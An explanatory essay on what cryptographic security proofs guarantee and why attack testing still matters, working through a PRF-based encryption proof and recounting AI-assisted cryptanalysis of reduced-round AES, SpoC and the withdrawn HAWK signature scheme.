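# Security proofs and attack testing: why a system proven secure must still be attacked

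## What does a proof of security say?

Cryptography is the study of keeping messages secret, and of detecting forgeries, when an adversary can listen to or interfere with the channel. For most of its history, people trusted a cipher because nobody had broken it. This is weak evidence because, as *Building Confidence in Cryptographic Protocols* (Wiggers and Hoyland) points out, designers who fail to break their own system may simply not be clever enough. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have therefore also written security proofs, which are mathematical arguments that every attacker of a stated kind fails against a stated model of a system, given stated assumptions. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) estimates that roughly half of the academic work in the field now takes this approach.

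The word "proof" can mislead here. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, which looks back on fifteen years of their critical papers, call "provable security" an oxymoron and would rather speak of an "argument", although they think such arguments well worth having. The result of a security proof is always a conditional statement, and nearly all of them fit one template:

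> If assumption A holds, then every attacker of class C with resources t wins game G against model M with advantage at most ε.

The model, M, is a mathematical description of the system that specifies which algorithms run, on which inputs, and in which order. The proof does not cover anything this description omits, such as the time a chip takes or the wording of an error message.

G is a security game, which precisely defines what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. A referee program picks the secret key, answers the attacker's requests according to the rules, and checks at the end whether the attacker has won.

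C and t limit the attacker. C might be "all programs that can see encryptions of messages of their own choosing", and t counts running time, requests and data. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, count these resources separately because it is usually harder for an attacker to get an honest user to encrypt something than to run computations on their own computer. Within these limits, "every attacker" includes programs that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot cover. Together, G, C and t specify the threat model: the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

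The advantage measures how much better the attacker does than random guessing. If the task is to guess a hidden bit, a coin toss succeeds half the time, so only a success rate above one half counts. A is usually a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. A reduction links A to the rest of the statement by turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem.

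### One proof in full

Alice and Bob share a secret key k. They also have a public recipe F which, for each key, turns an n-bit input into an n-bit output. To encrypt an n-bit message m, Alice picks a fresh random n-bit string r and sends

> (r, F_k(r) XOR m)

where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing twice with the same string changes nothing, so Bob reads r, computes F_k(r) himself, and XORs it off to recover m. An eavesdropper sees r too, but without k cannot compute the mask F_k(r).

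Without the random r, the scheme would always encrypt the same message in the same way. *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* (Rosulek, 2021) shows that no such scheme can meet the definition of security below, because anyone can see when a message repeats.

That definition is the "left-or-right" game of Bellare and colleagues:

1. The referee picks a random key k and a hidden bit b.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m_0 and m_1, and receives an encryption of m_b. The attacker may do this q times, choosing each pair in the light of earlier answers.
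3. The attacker guesses b.

The advantage is the probability that the attacker answers 1 when b is 1, minus the probability that the attacker answers 1 when b is 0. An attacker who guesses at random has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1. Letting the attacker choose the messages is realistic, since real attackers sometimes influence what their victims encrypt. A scheme that is secure even then also hides messages the attacker did not choose. It may still reveal their length, because the two messages in each pair must be equally long.

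The assumption is about F alone and is defined by a separate game. A program D, called the distinguisher, chooses inputs to a function and sees only the outputs. The function is either F_k for a random key k or a truly random function, which is equivalent to a table with an independent random entry for each of the 2^n possible inputs. D's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases. F is pseudorandom if every D with feasible resources has a small advantage, and ε_F denotes the largest such advantage.

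Suppose an attacker wins the left-or-right game with advantage Adv. The reduction uses this attacker to build D. D chooses the random bit b itself and runs the attacker. Each time the attacker submits a pair, D picks a random r, queries the box at r, XORs the output with m_b, and returns the result along with r. When the attacker guesses b, D outputs 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

If the box holds F_k, the attacker is playing exactly the real game and guesses correctly with probability (1 + Adv)/2. If the box holds a random function, the attacker is playing against an ideal version of the scheme, with some other advantage Adv_ideal, and guesses correctly with probability (1 + Adv_ideal)/2. D's advantage is the difference between these, (Adv − Adv_ideal)/2, and by assumption it is at most ε_F. So

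> Adv ≤ 2ε_F + Adv_ideal.

D takes little more time than the attacker and makes q queries to the box, so the same ε_F applies to any attacker of roughly the same size.

What remains is to bound Adv_ideal, and no assumption enters here. As long as the q values of r are all different, every mask is a fresh random string that Alice uses once. XORing a message with such a string gives a result that is itself uniformly random, whichever message went in, so the attacker learns nothing about b. The attacker can gain only if two values of r coincide. There are q(q−1)/2 pairs of values, and each pair coincides with probability 1/2^n. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum, q(q−1)/2^(n+1), or about q²/2^(n+1). Hence

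> Adv ≤ 2ε_F + q²/2^(n+1).

Bellare and colleagues analyze a version of the scheme for longer messages. They state the last term at twice this size, though the sum in their proof gives the smaller figure. For longer messages, the relevant count is the total number of n-bit blocks, as the lecture note *Security of the Counter Mode* shows for a close relative of the scheme.

With q = 2^32 messages (about 4.3 billion), the collision term is 2^64/2^129 = 2^-65 for n = 128, which is less than one in thirty billion billion. For n = 64, it is 2^64/2^65 = 1/2.

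Bellare and colleagues give a matching attack, which shows that the bound of one half is not a loose estimate. The attacker submits pairs whose left message is all zeros and whose right messages are all different, then waits for a value of r to repeat. If the two masked strings that go with that r are equal, the referee is encrypting the left messages; if they differ, it is encrypting the right ones. The attacker's advantage equals the chance of a repeat, which with these numbers is at least 1 − e^(-1/2), or about 0.39. At eight bytes a message, the 2^32 messages total about 34 gigabytes, which is not a lot of traffic.

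Cryptographers call the limit of about 2^(n/2) uses the birthday bound, after the puzzle about shared birthdays in a small group. In practice, F is generally a block cipher, which uses a key to scramble blocks of a fixed size. Lecture slides by Heninger list the older 64-bit block ciphers as insecure, with a birthday bound of 2^32. They list AES, the current standard, as secure, with 128-bit blocks and a bound of 2^64. Even 128-bit blocks may become too small for some users. In December 2024 the US standards institute, NIST (2024), proposed standardising a variant of AES with wider blocks, citing growing demand for processing large volumes of data.

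A block cipher also never maps two inputs to the same output, whereas a random function occasionally does. Bellare and colleagues add q²/2^(n+1) to ε_F to account for this difference, and the reduction doubles that term. This hardly matters at n = 128, but at n = 64 the bound rises to 1.5. Since no advantage can exceed 1, the theorem then rules out no attack.

Nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom. In *Notes for Lecture 5*, Trevisan (2009) gives the typical conjecture for 128-bit keys and blocks (n = 128), which is security as high as an advantage of 2^-40 against attackers of complexity 2^60. With that figure, 2ε_F is 2^-39, far larger than the 2^-65 from collisions, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that F is pseudorandom. The evidence for that assumption is that cryptanalysts have attacked such ciphers for years without doing better.

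The value of ε also depends on the game, so anyone who quotes it has to name the game. Trevisan proves the same scheme secure in a game where the attacker gets encryptions of chosen messages as before but has only one challenge ciphertext to identify. A collision then helps the attacker only if the r of that ciphertext turns up again, so the collision term is about q/2^n. For q = 2^32 and n = 64 that is one in four billion, against one half in the left-or-right game. Both theorems are correct, but Trevisan's covers the safety of a single message, while the left-or-right theorem covers all of them together. Bellare and colleagues show that a bound for a single challenge does not carry over to the left-or-right game without loss.

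### Where these proofs come from

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the one-time pad, which XORs each message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, gives an eavesdropper no information, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. He also proved that such unconditional secrecy always needs about as much key as message, which makes it impractical for most purposes. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students, avoided this requirement by defining security against attackers with limited computing power and proving a scheme secure by reduction. Their definitions were asymptotic, describing what happens as keys grow without limit, so they did not apply to a cipher with one fixed key size. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway developed what they called practice-oriented provable security, which replaces the limit with explicit formulas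 like the one above. Rogaway recalls that they were reacting against work such as an account of Kerberos, a widely used login system, written as a play in which a designer proposes a protocol, a friendly adversary breaks it, and the designer patches it, until the adversary has no more objections. He thought this was exactly the method that cryptographers had learned to avoid. The formulas also gave engineers numerical bounds. For a standard method of authenticating messages with AES, he calculates that an attacker who sees a billion messages of one kilobyte each gains a chance of forgery at most 2^-55 above the insecurity of AES itself.

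### Guarantees of other kinds

People use "proven" for at least two further sorts of result, and neither is a reduction.

A machine-checked proof about code establishes that a program meets its written specification on every input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. For the scheme above, the specification might require that a routine outputs r and F_k(r) XOR m and never writes outside its own memory. Such a proof need not rely on a hard problem. It relies instead on the correctness of a trusted base, which consists of the compiler, the processor, and the specification itself.

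Computers can check reductions too, so knowing that a proof was checked by computer does not tell us which sort of result it is. In *Formal Proofs for Cryptography*, Gaboardi and Stoughton use EasyCrypt, a program for checking cryptographic proofs, to check a proof for the encryption scheme above. Wiggers and Hoyland describe a proof of nearly 500,000 lines for KEMTLS, which adapts the protocol that secures web connections to withstand quantum computers. Both proofs are about designs, and Gaboardi and Stoughton note that somebody still has to implement the randomness and the pseudorandom function.

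The remaining kind of proof concerns learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for any input within a stated distance of a given one, such as every image that differs from a particular photograph by less than a fixed amount per pixel. Differential privacy is a provable limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. These guarantees typically need no hardness assumption and hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they are narrow. A robustness certificate, for example, covers only changes within the stated distance, and an attacker may choose a kind of change that the distance does not measure.

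### How a deployed system can escape its theorem

Every part of the template is a place where a real system and its theorem can come apart. Koblitz and Menezes draw a practical lesson from this: because a proof rules out certain attacks, testers can spend their effort on the remaining ones and on the assumptions. (So can real attackers, as they also note, crediting Brian Snow.) For the worked example and its relatives, these are the places to look:

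- The assumption is false. DES, the standard before AES, has 56-bit keys, and a machine that can try all 2^56 of them can tell DES from a random function. With DES as F the theorem remains true, but ε_F is close to 1 and the guarantee is empty.
- The bound is too weak for the way people use the system. This is the case of n = 64 and 2^32 messages; in other proofs the reduction itself loses far more.
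- The argument contains a mistake. Once a random function has taken the place of F, it is easy to imagine that the proof is finished, as Rosulek warns. A proof that stopped there would leave out the collision term, and the attack with the all-zero messages would refute it.
- A component is idealised. The proof takes each r to be perfectly random, yet Rogaway reports that implementers routinely fail to supply adequate random bits, and any two messages sent with the same r give away their XOR. Many other proofs treat a hash function as a random function that everyone can query, a so-called random oracle.
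- The attacker has an ability that the game omits. In the left-or-right game nobody decrypts anything for the attacker. Suppose a server does. The attacker intercepts a ciphertext, flips every bit of its second part, submits the altered version, and gets back the original message with every bit flipped. Bellare and colleagues state openly that the schemes they prove secure fail against attackers of this kind. Timing and other side channels belong here as well.
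- The deployed code or protocol differs from the model. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for the step in which two Bluetooth devices agree on a key and their owner checks that both display the same six digits. Koblitz and Menezes trace what went wrong. In the proof, the devices compute those digits from the whole of the two curve points they exchange, each of which has two coordinates; in the actual standard they use only the first coordinate of each. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann altered the second coordinates in transit. The digits still matched, and with probability one quarter both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

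## What does an attack prove, and what does a failed attack prove?

Biham and Neumann needed one working attack to show that Bluetooth pairing was insecure. No number of failed attacks could have shown that it was secure. The reasoning behind this asymmetry has three steps:

1. To call a system secure is to claim that no attack of a certain kind succeeds against it. In the template above, C, t and G fix the kind.
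2. A working attack of that kind is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes a claim that there are none.
3. A failed attempt eliminates only itself. The remaining possible attacks are far too many to go through.

What an attack refutes depends on whether the attacker kept to the rules of the game. If an attacker within the stated resources wins the left-or-right game against the scheme (r, F_k(r) XOR m) more often than the bound allows, then either F is not pseudorandom or the proof contains a mistake. If the attacker instead gets a server to decrypt altered ciphertexts, which the game does not permit, the theorem is still true, but the claim that the deployed system keeps messages secret is false. Engineers need to replace the cipher if F is not pseudorandom, whereas the decryption attack calls for a check that rejects altered ciphertexts.

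### Why cryptographers invite attacks

Mathematical arguments for the strength of ciphers are older than modern security proofs, and the early ones often failed. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), the paper that proposed public-key cryptography, recalls that writers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often argued that a cipher was strong because it had a huge number of possible keys. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, but a codebreaker can break it by counting how often each letter occurs instead of trying every key. Codebreakers defeated so many ciphers backed by such arguments that cryptographers lost confidence in proof and came to rely on attack testing instead.

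Diffie and Hellman credit this approach to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in the 1880s. Kerckhoffs is better known for the principle that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A designer who follows that principle can publish everything but the key and let everyone attack the cipher. Diffie and Hellman's ultimate test was an attack by skilled cryptanalysts under the conditions most favourable to them, such as letting them choose the messages to encrypt. They also hoped that the new theory of computational difficulty would restore proof as the best way to certify a cipher. That has partly happened, but today's proofs rely on assumptions that are still trusted because cryptanalysts have tried to break them and failed.

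NIST made this kind of testing a public procedure when it looked for a successor to DES. It called for designs in 1997, accepted fifteen in 1998, and asked the public to attack them. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the fifteen, and NIST's staff confirmed weaknesses in three of those five, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA. Five candidates advanced to the next round, including Rijndael, which became AES. According to the report, nobody had submitted any security analysis of some candidates. The ciphers with no known attack therefore included some that experts had tried hard to break and some that they had ignored.

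NIST later ran similar competitions for hash functions, for encryption on small devices and, starting in 2016, for schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 183 candidates from the four competitions, comprising AES and all the designs that did not win. Practical attacks are known for at least 47 of them, about one in four. Nearly all of the 47 were eliminated in the first two rounds, which suggests that the procedure mostly works. The exception is SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had reached the fourth round when two mathematicians broke it.

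### Which claims an attack can refute

An attack refutes a claim only if other people can confirm that it worked. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor (2003) describes a designer, Alice, who presents a new signature scheme with a proof. The assumption in her proof is hardly weaker than "this signature scheme is secure", so the proof adds almost nothing. Naor proposes ranking assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false, if they are false, by solving a public puzzle. Anyone who can break the assumption must be able to solve the puzzle with high probability, and anyone who can solve it must be able to break the assumption.

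Naor calls an assumption efficiently falsifiable if the puzzle is short and a solution is quick to check. The work of setting and checking the puzzle may grow only with the size of the problem and log(1/ε), where ε is the success rate that the assumption allows an attacker. The assumption that factoring is hard qualifies, but the puzzle can't be a single large number to factor, because an attacker who can factor one number in a million may already violate the assumption and would still almost certainly fail on that number. Naor instead publishes a short condition that a great many numbers meet, and the solver may factor any one of them.

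He knows no such shortcut for the related RSA problem, so the puzzle has to list about 1/ε instances, or about a trillion when ε = 2^-40. This makes the assumption "falsifiable" but not efficiently so.

Assumptions about the security of block ciphers such as AES are harder to falsify. In the game that defines a pseudorandom function, the attacker chooses each input after seeing earlier outputs, so nobody can publish the puzzle in advance. An evaluator has to run the attacker's program, answer its queries, and count how often it wins. Naor calls such assumptions "somewhat falsifiable", and describes finding a fast block cipher with a short puzzle as the most outstanding open problem his classification raises. A few assumptions can't be tested even this way. One states that for every program that outputs a certain pair of numbers, there is another that also outputs a secret exponent linking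 them. Presenting a program that outputs such pairs doesn't refute the assumption, because the second program might exist even if nobody has found it.

Naor admits that his ranking ignores the history of attempts to break an assumption. That history is a major reason for adopting an assumption, and for AES it is nearly the only reason.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, asks the same question about security advice and finds that the answer depends on whether the advice is claimed to be sufficient or necessary for security. One successful attack on a system that follows the advice refutes the claim that the advice is sufficient. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require showing that some system is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. For example, Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for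 fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

As a result, new evidence can add a precaution to the list but can never remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, following this advice is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. He suggests stating the conditions under which a precaution should visibly improve outcomes, so that a lack of improvement would count against it.

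Security theorems are refutable in Herley's sense, since they claim that certain assumptions are enough. A successful attack will reveal a mistaken assumption about what attackers cannot do, such as factor large numbers, but nothing will reveal a mistaken assumption about what attackers can do. For example, Rosulek's result that encryption without randomness fails the standard definition assumes an attacker who can see messages repeat and exploit it, and someone who uses such a scheme may never face one. The result proves that randomness is necessary to meet the definition, not that it is necessary to avoid harm. Requiring a precaution that may be unneeded seems acceptable in cryptography, where, as Herley notes, most of the burden falls once, at the design stage, whereas users have to follow password rules every day.

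*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do.

### What failed attempts can measure

Failed attacks give information about a system's security when the attempts resemble a random sample. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on a system, such as a cipher or a chatbot's filter, and each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p. The probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.05 at p = 1% and smaller for any larger p. So 300 failures with no successes give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 1%. For n failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

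This guarantee is weak compared with those in the previous section. Testers would need about 10^20 failed attempts to lower the bound to 2^-65, the size of the collision term. Even a true success rate of 1% may be far too high when attempts are easy to make, because an attacker who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting in. If the testers' 300 attempts were all variations on one idea, they may have failed for the same reason and provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

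A more basic limit is that p depends on the attacker as much as on the system. The bound holds only for further attempts of the same kind, so the tests give no bound for an attacker who knows something the testers did not.

### Attacks on weakened ciphers

Cryptanalysts learn more from failed attacks by attacking weakened versions of a cipher and recording how far they get. AES-128, which uses 128-bit keys, applies nearly the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Fluri and colleagues report that the best attacks take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six, and 2^100 for seven. Trying every key would take 2^128. Any laptop can therefore break five rounds almost instantly, but no existing computer could complete the attack on seven.

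Nechvatal and colleagues describe a "security margin" based on such results. If a cipher needs ten rounds to resist known attacks and has twelve, its margin is 20%. AES-128 has a margin of about 43% if we simply count from the seven rounds for which an attack exists. They stress that these figures are estimates that depend on the current state of cryptanalysis. The margin also covers only attacks that extra rounds make harder, so it leaves out, for example, weaknesses in how a cipher derives its round keys.

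Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview made the seven-round attack faster in July 2026. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker prepares a large table of intermediate values, then guesses some unknown values and looks for a match in the table. In one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip that guess. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but after further optimisations the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, depending on how one counts running time.

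The attack still requires about 2^105 chosen plaintexts. A billion machines that each encrypt a billion blocks per second would need more than a million years to supply them. The attack also needs 256 times as much data as another seven-round attack that Fluri and colleagues list, which takes about 2^99 time. Attacks still reach only seven rounds, so the safety margin in rounds is unchanged, and full AES is as safe in practice as before.

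Since nobody can run this attack, it is also harder to check than a practical one. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers, who were not cryptographers by training, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. A preliminary result in the same announcement concerns LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Anthropic reports one that uses fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. This attack is easy to check by running it against a random key and seeing whether it recovers the key. The company had not yet published the details, but if the result holds up, 13 rounds of LEA went from safe in practice to broken in a single step. Such jumps can't be predicted from a security margin based on the best known attack.

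### Automated attackers on known and unknown targets

CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues built to track such abilities, contains 191 tasks, each about one cryptographic scheme. People have published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. For nearly all of the other 142, the designers found no such attack, so they supply three weakened versions of each scheme alongside the original. The model under test receives the source code and has two hours to write an attack program. A separate program referees the security game. The evaluators then rerun the attack with fresh keys. If the task is to guess a hidden bit, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games, which random guessing achieves about once in a thousand tries.

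Each of the five models had two runs per task, and one success was enough:

| Model | Broken, of 49 with known practical attacks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 | Success rate on the other schemes at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

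The last column is less alarming than it looks. Between them the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten fell to bugs in the sample code, two to gaps in the written specification, and only two to flaws in the design itself. One of those two was KINDI, whose published security proof contains an error. The other was SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for cryptography on small devices. When both the message and the accompanying unencrypted data are empty, SpoC-128 skips its initial scrambling step. Two encryption requests, one for an empty message and one for a single block, then reveal enough of the internal state for an attacker to run the scrambling backwards and recover the key. Two of the models found this attack independently. Earlier public attacks worked only against weakened versions of SpoC or, with a great deal of data, against a smaller variant.

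We can also use the 49 schemes with known attacks to judge how much to trust a failed attack, because an attacker who fails on one of these must have missed something. Mythos 5 missed 7 of the 49. Suppose we know only that a new scheme comes from a pool in which one in four has a practical break, as with the NIST candidates above. If an attacker who misses one break in seven tries the scheme and fails, the chance that it is breakable drops from 25% to about 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, broke none of the 49, so if it failed on the new scheme, the chance would stay at 25%.

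The figure of 5% is probably too optimistic. People had already found the known attacks, and the models may remember some from training. As a control, the benchmark includes AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The task was to recover a secret reused with many public starting values. Some models recovered it from 25 or more values by simpler methods, but none did from 15 or 11, where the published attack still works.

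Many of the failures also had more to do with the time limit than with the strength of the schemes. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49, including SIKE after 8.9 hours, and its total on the other schemes rose from 61 to 75. In most of the new successes, the two-hour run had already found the weakness but had not finished the attack. Prompting matters too. In Anthropic's AES project, the first runs ended with messages that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher. The same model produced the seven-round improvement after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new and difficult ideas.

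### What past survival is worth

How much a scheme's survival proves depends on how capable its attackers were, and automated attackers are improving quickly, so older records of survival are becoming weaker evidence. The number of known-broken schemes that Claude models solved in two hours rose from 9 for Sonnet 4.5 to 30 for Opus 4.6 and 42 for Mythos 5. HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and three of the benchmark's authors work there, but anyone can rerun an attack program that recovers keys, so at least the practical breaks can be checked without trusting the company.

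Survival is stronger evidence of security for some schemes than for others. Cryptanalysts have studied AES for more than two decades, and a recent effort using about $100,000 of computing improved a hopelessly impractical attack on seven rounds by only a constant factor. I count that as mild evidence in favour of AES, since a new kind of attacker tried and did not get far. SpoC had received much less scrutiny, and it seems to have survived until 2026 mainly because nobody had checked how it handles an empty message. Many schemes that fell out of competitions early are probably in the same position.

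Wikström (2019) observes in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* that breaking one assumption, construction or system can reduce trust in any other. The HAWK attack does not carry over to other lattice-based schemes, so it gives no direct reason to think they are broken. But it shows that expert review of this length can miss a weakness that a model then finds in days, and people relied on similar review in deciding to trust the other schemes.

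Designers can run the new attackers on their own schemes before anyone deploys them, and if a strong attacker fails to break a scheme, that restores some of the lost confidence. This does not help with messages already sent. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and try to decrypt it later, so a cipher meant to protect a secret for thirty years must also withstand the attackers that appear during that time.

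## What if the hardness assumption fails or the bound is too weak?

The theorem for the scheme (r, F_k(r) XOR m) limits an attacker's advantage to 2ε_F + q²/2^(n+1). The first term grows if someone finds a better way to tell F from a random function, and the second grows as people encrypt more messages. If either term becomes large enough, the bound is too weak to be useful, even though the proof is still correct.

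A false assumption does not necessarily lead to an attack on the scheme, because a reduction turns attacks into solutions of the hard problem, not the other way round. Solving the problem by another route removes the reason to trust the scheme, but may not provide a way to break it. In 2024, an assumption behind the signature scheme HAWK proved false, but no attack followed. In 2026, a different problem that HAWK relied on turned out to be much easier than its designers had thought, and they abandoned the scheme.

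### What HAWK relied on

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. HAWK's designers wanted signatures that were short, quick to compute and safe from quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (14 May 2026) lists HAWK as the only lattice-based scheme.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of steps that together reach every point of the grid. For example, the steps (1, 2) and (3, 7) are a basis for the points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. Multiplying two steps coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives a single number. Doing this for every pair of steps, including each step with itself, gives a table Q with rows (5, 17) and (17, 58). Anyone can work out the steps' lengths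 and the angle between them from Q, but not their directions. In HAWK, the basis B is the secret key and Q is the public key. To recover the key, an attacker has to find B or any other basis with the same Q.

This is easy in the plane. HAWK's table also has two rows and two columns, but each entry is a polynomial with n whole-number coefficients, so the lattice has 2n dimensions. The designers proposed n = 512 and n = 1024. Cryptographers call the problem of finding B the search module lattice isomorphism problem, or smLIP.

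An attacker might also forge signatures without finding a key. To rule this out, HAWK's designers gave a reduction to another assumption, omSVP, which states roughly that an attacker who has seen many short vectors of the lattice cannot produce a new one. The definition must not count trivial variants as new, such as an old vector with its sign reversed. In *Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP with Symplectic Automorphisms*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found a symmetry of the lattice that the definition had overlooked, and used it to show that omSVP was false. The forgery proof then guaranteed nothing, although Luo and colleagues had no attack on HAWK itself. The designers restored the proof by amending the definition to account for the symmetry, but cryptanalysts had not yet had much time to attack the new assumption.

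### The missing symmetry

The assumption about key recovery also came close to failing. Slides by Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, list two near misses. One known algorithm solves the problem when the table has a single entry instead of two rows and two columns. Others solve it for two rows and columns if the polynomials belong to a number system that fits inside the real numbers, which HAWK's does not. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, that an attacker who knew one further symmetry of the lattice could recover the key from a lattice of half the dimension. This would halve the number of bits of security, but nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

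Claude Mythos Preview found one, and Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the resulting attack. It starts from a simple operation on polynomials, τ, which reverses the sign of every coefficient of an odd power, so that 3 + 5x − 2x² becomes 3 − 5x − 2x². Earlier attacks on such problems had relied on a different operation, complex conjugation. Applying τ to each entry of the secret basis gives τ(B), and the attacker looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B):

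1. V depends on the secret key, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients the attacker can compute from Q. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice of dimension n, half that of the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker searches this lattice for its shortest vectors. There are n + 2 of them, and a quick test of which entries are odd and which are even singles out V and −V.
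3. V supplies the symmetry that Van Gent and Pulles needed. Their method leads to another lattice of dimension n, whose shortest vectors give the attacker a working key.

Nearly all the effort goes into the searches for short vectors, and their cost grows exponentially with the dimension in which the attacker has to search:

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search dimension, best earlier attack | 211 | 452 | 940 |
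| Search dimension, new attack | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Total cost in logic gates, earlier | not stated | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Total cost in logic gates, new | not stated | at most 2^108 | at most 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a reduced-size version of HAWK that its designers published as a target for attackers. A common rule of thumb estimates that one search in dimension β takes 2^(0.292β) steps. For HAWK-256, that gives 2^62 steps before the new attack and 2^38 after it. Anthropic announced a fall from 2^64 to 2^38, but *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that 2^64 does not appear in the paper's table of estimates. These figures do not count computer instructions. The Hacker News gives the released program's expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, which is about 2^52 clock cycles at three billion cycles per second per core.

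Straznickas and Weis recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and the designers' own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. They did not attempt HAWK-512, where the attack would take an estimated 2^108 operations, more than anyone can carry out. A less cautious estimate, using the designers' own methods, is about 2^81. Both figures are too low for NIST's weakest security category, which requires an attack to take about as much computation as a search for an AES-128 key, or 2^143 gates by NIST's estimate.

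The model worked on the attack for 60 hours, which cost about $100,000. The person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on how to organise the work. One of the model's parallel agents dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another made it work. The blog Cryptography Engineering calls it worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had.

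### Other attacks and the withdrawal

Two other attacks on HAWK appeared within the same two weeks as Anthropic's. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that Hengyi Luo posted one to NIST's mailing list, in a draft dated 17 July, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced it with little human guidance. Luo's attack searches in dimension 3n/4 + 1, or 385 for HAWK-512, so it is weaker than Anthropic's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) reached the same dimension by building on earlier work on HAWK, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, submitted on 30 July. Given these other attacks, it seems likely that HAWK would have been broken soon even without Mythos.

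A more ambitious attack, published in June 2026 by Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn, failed. Their algorithm was supposed to recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, so larger keys would hardly have helped, but their analysis depended on four unproven heuristics. Saarinen spent two days implementing the algorithm with the help of two language models (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). The algorithm guesses repeatedly, so its running time depends on how quickly the chance of a correct guess shrinks as n grows. The guess succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16. The second result proves little, since even at the n = 8 rate, 51 trials would yield only about 0.35 successes on average. The better evidence is that a quantity governing the odds of a correct guess rose from 242 to 87,330 when n doubled, which is far too fast for a polynomial-time attack. One of the attack's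 designers later accepted that one of the heuristics was wrong. An attack that nobody has run can therefore depend on a false assumption, just as a proof can.

Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day. According to The Hacker News, they confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the search, and concluded that the obvious remedies, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports a comparison from NIST's mailing list that explains why: HAWK-1024's public key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardised. HAWK was never deployed, so nobody had to replace it.

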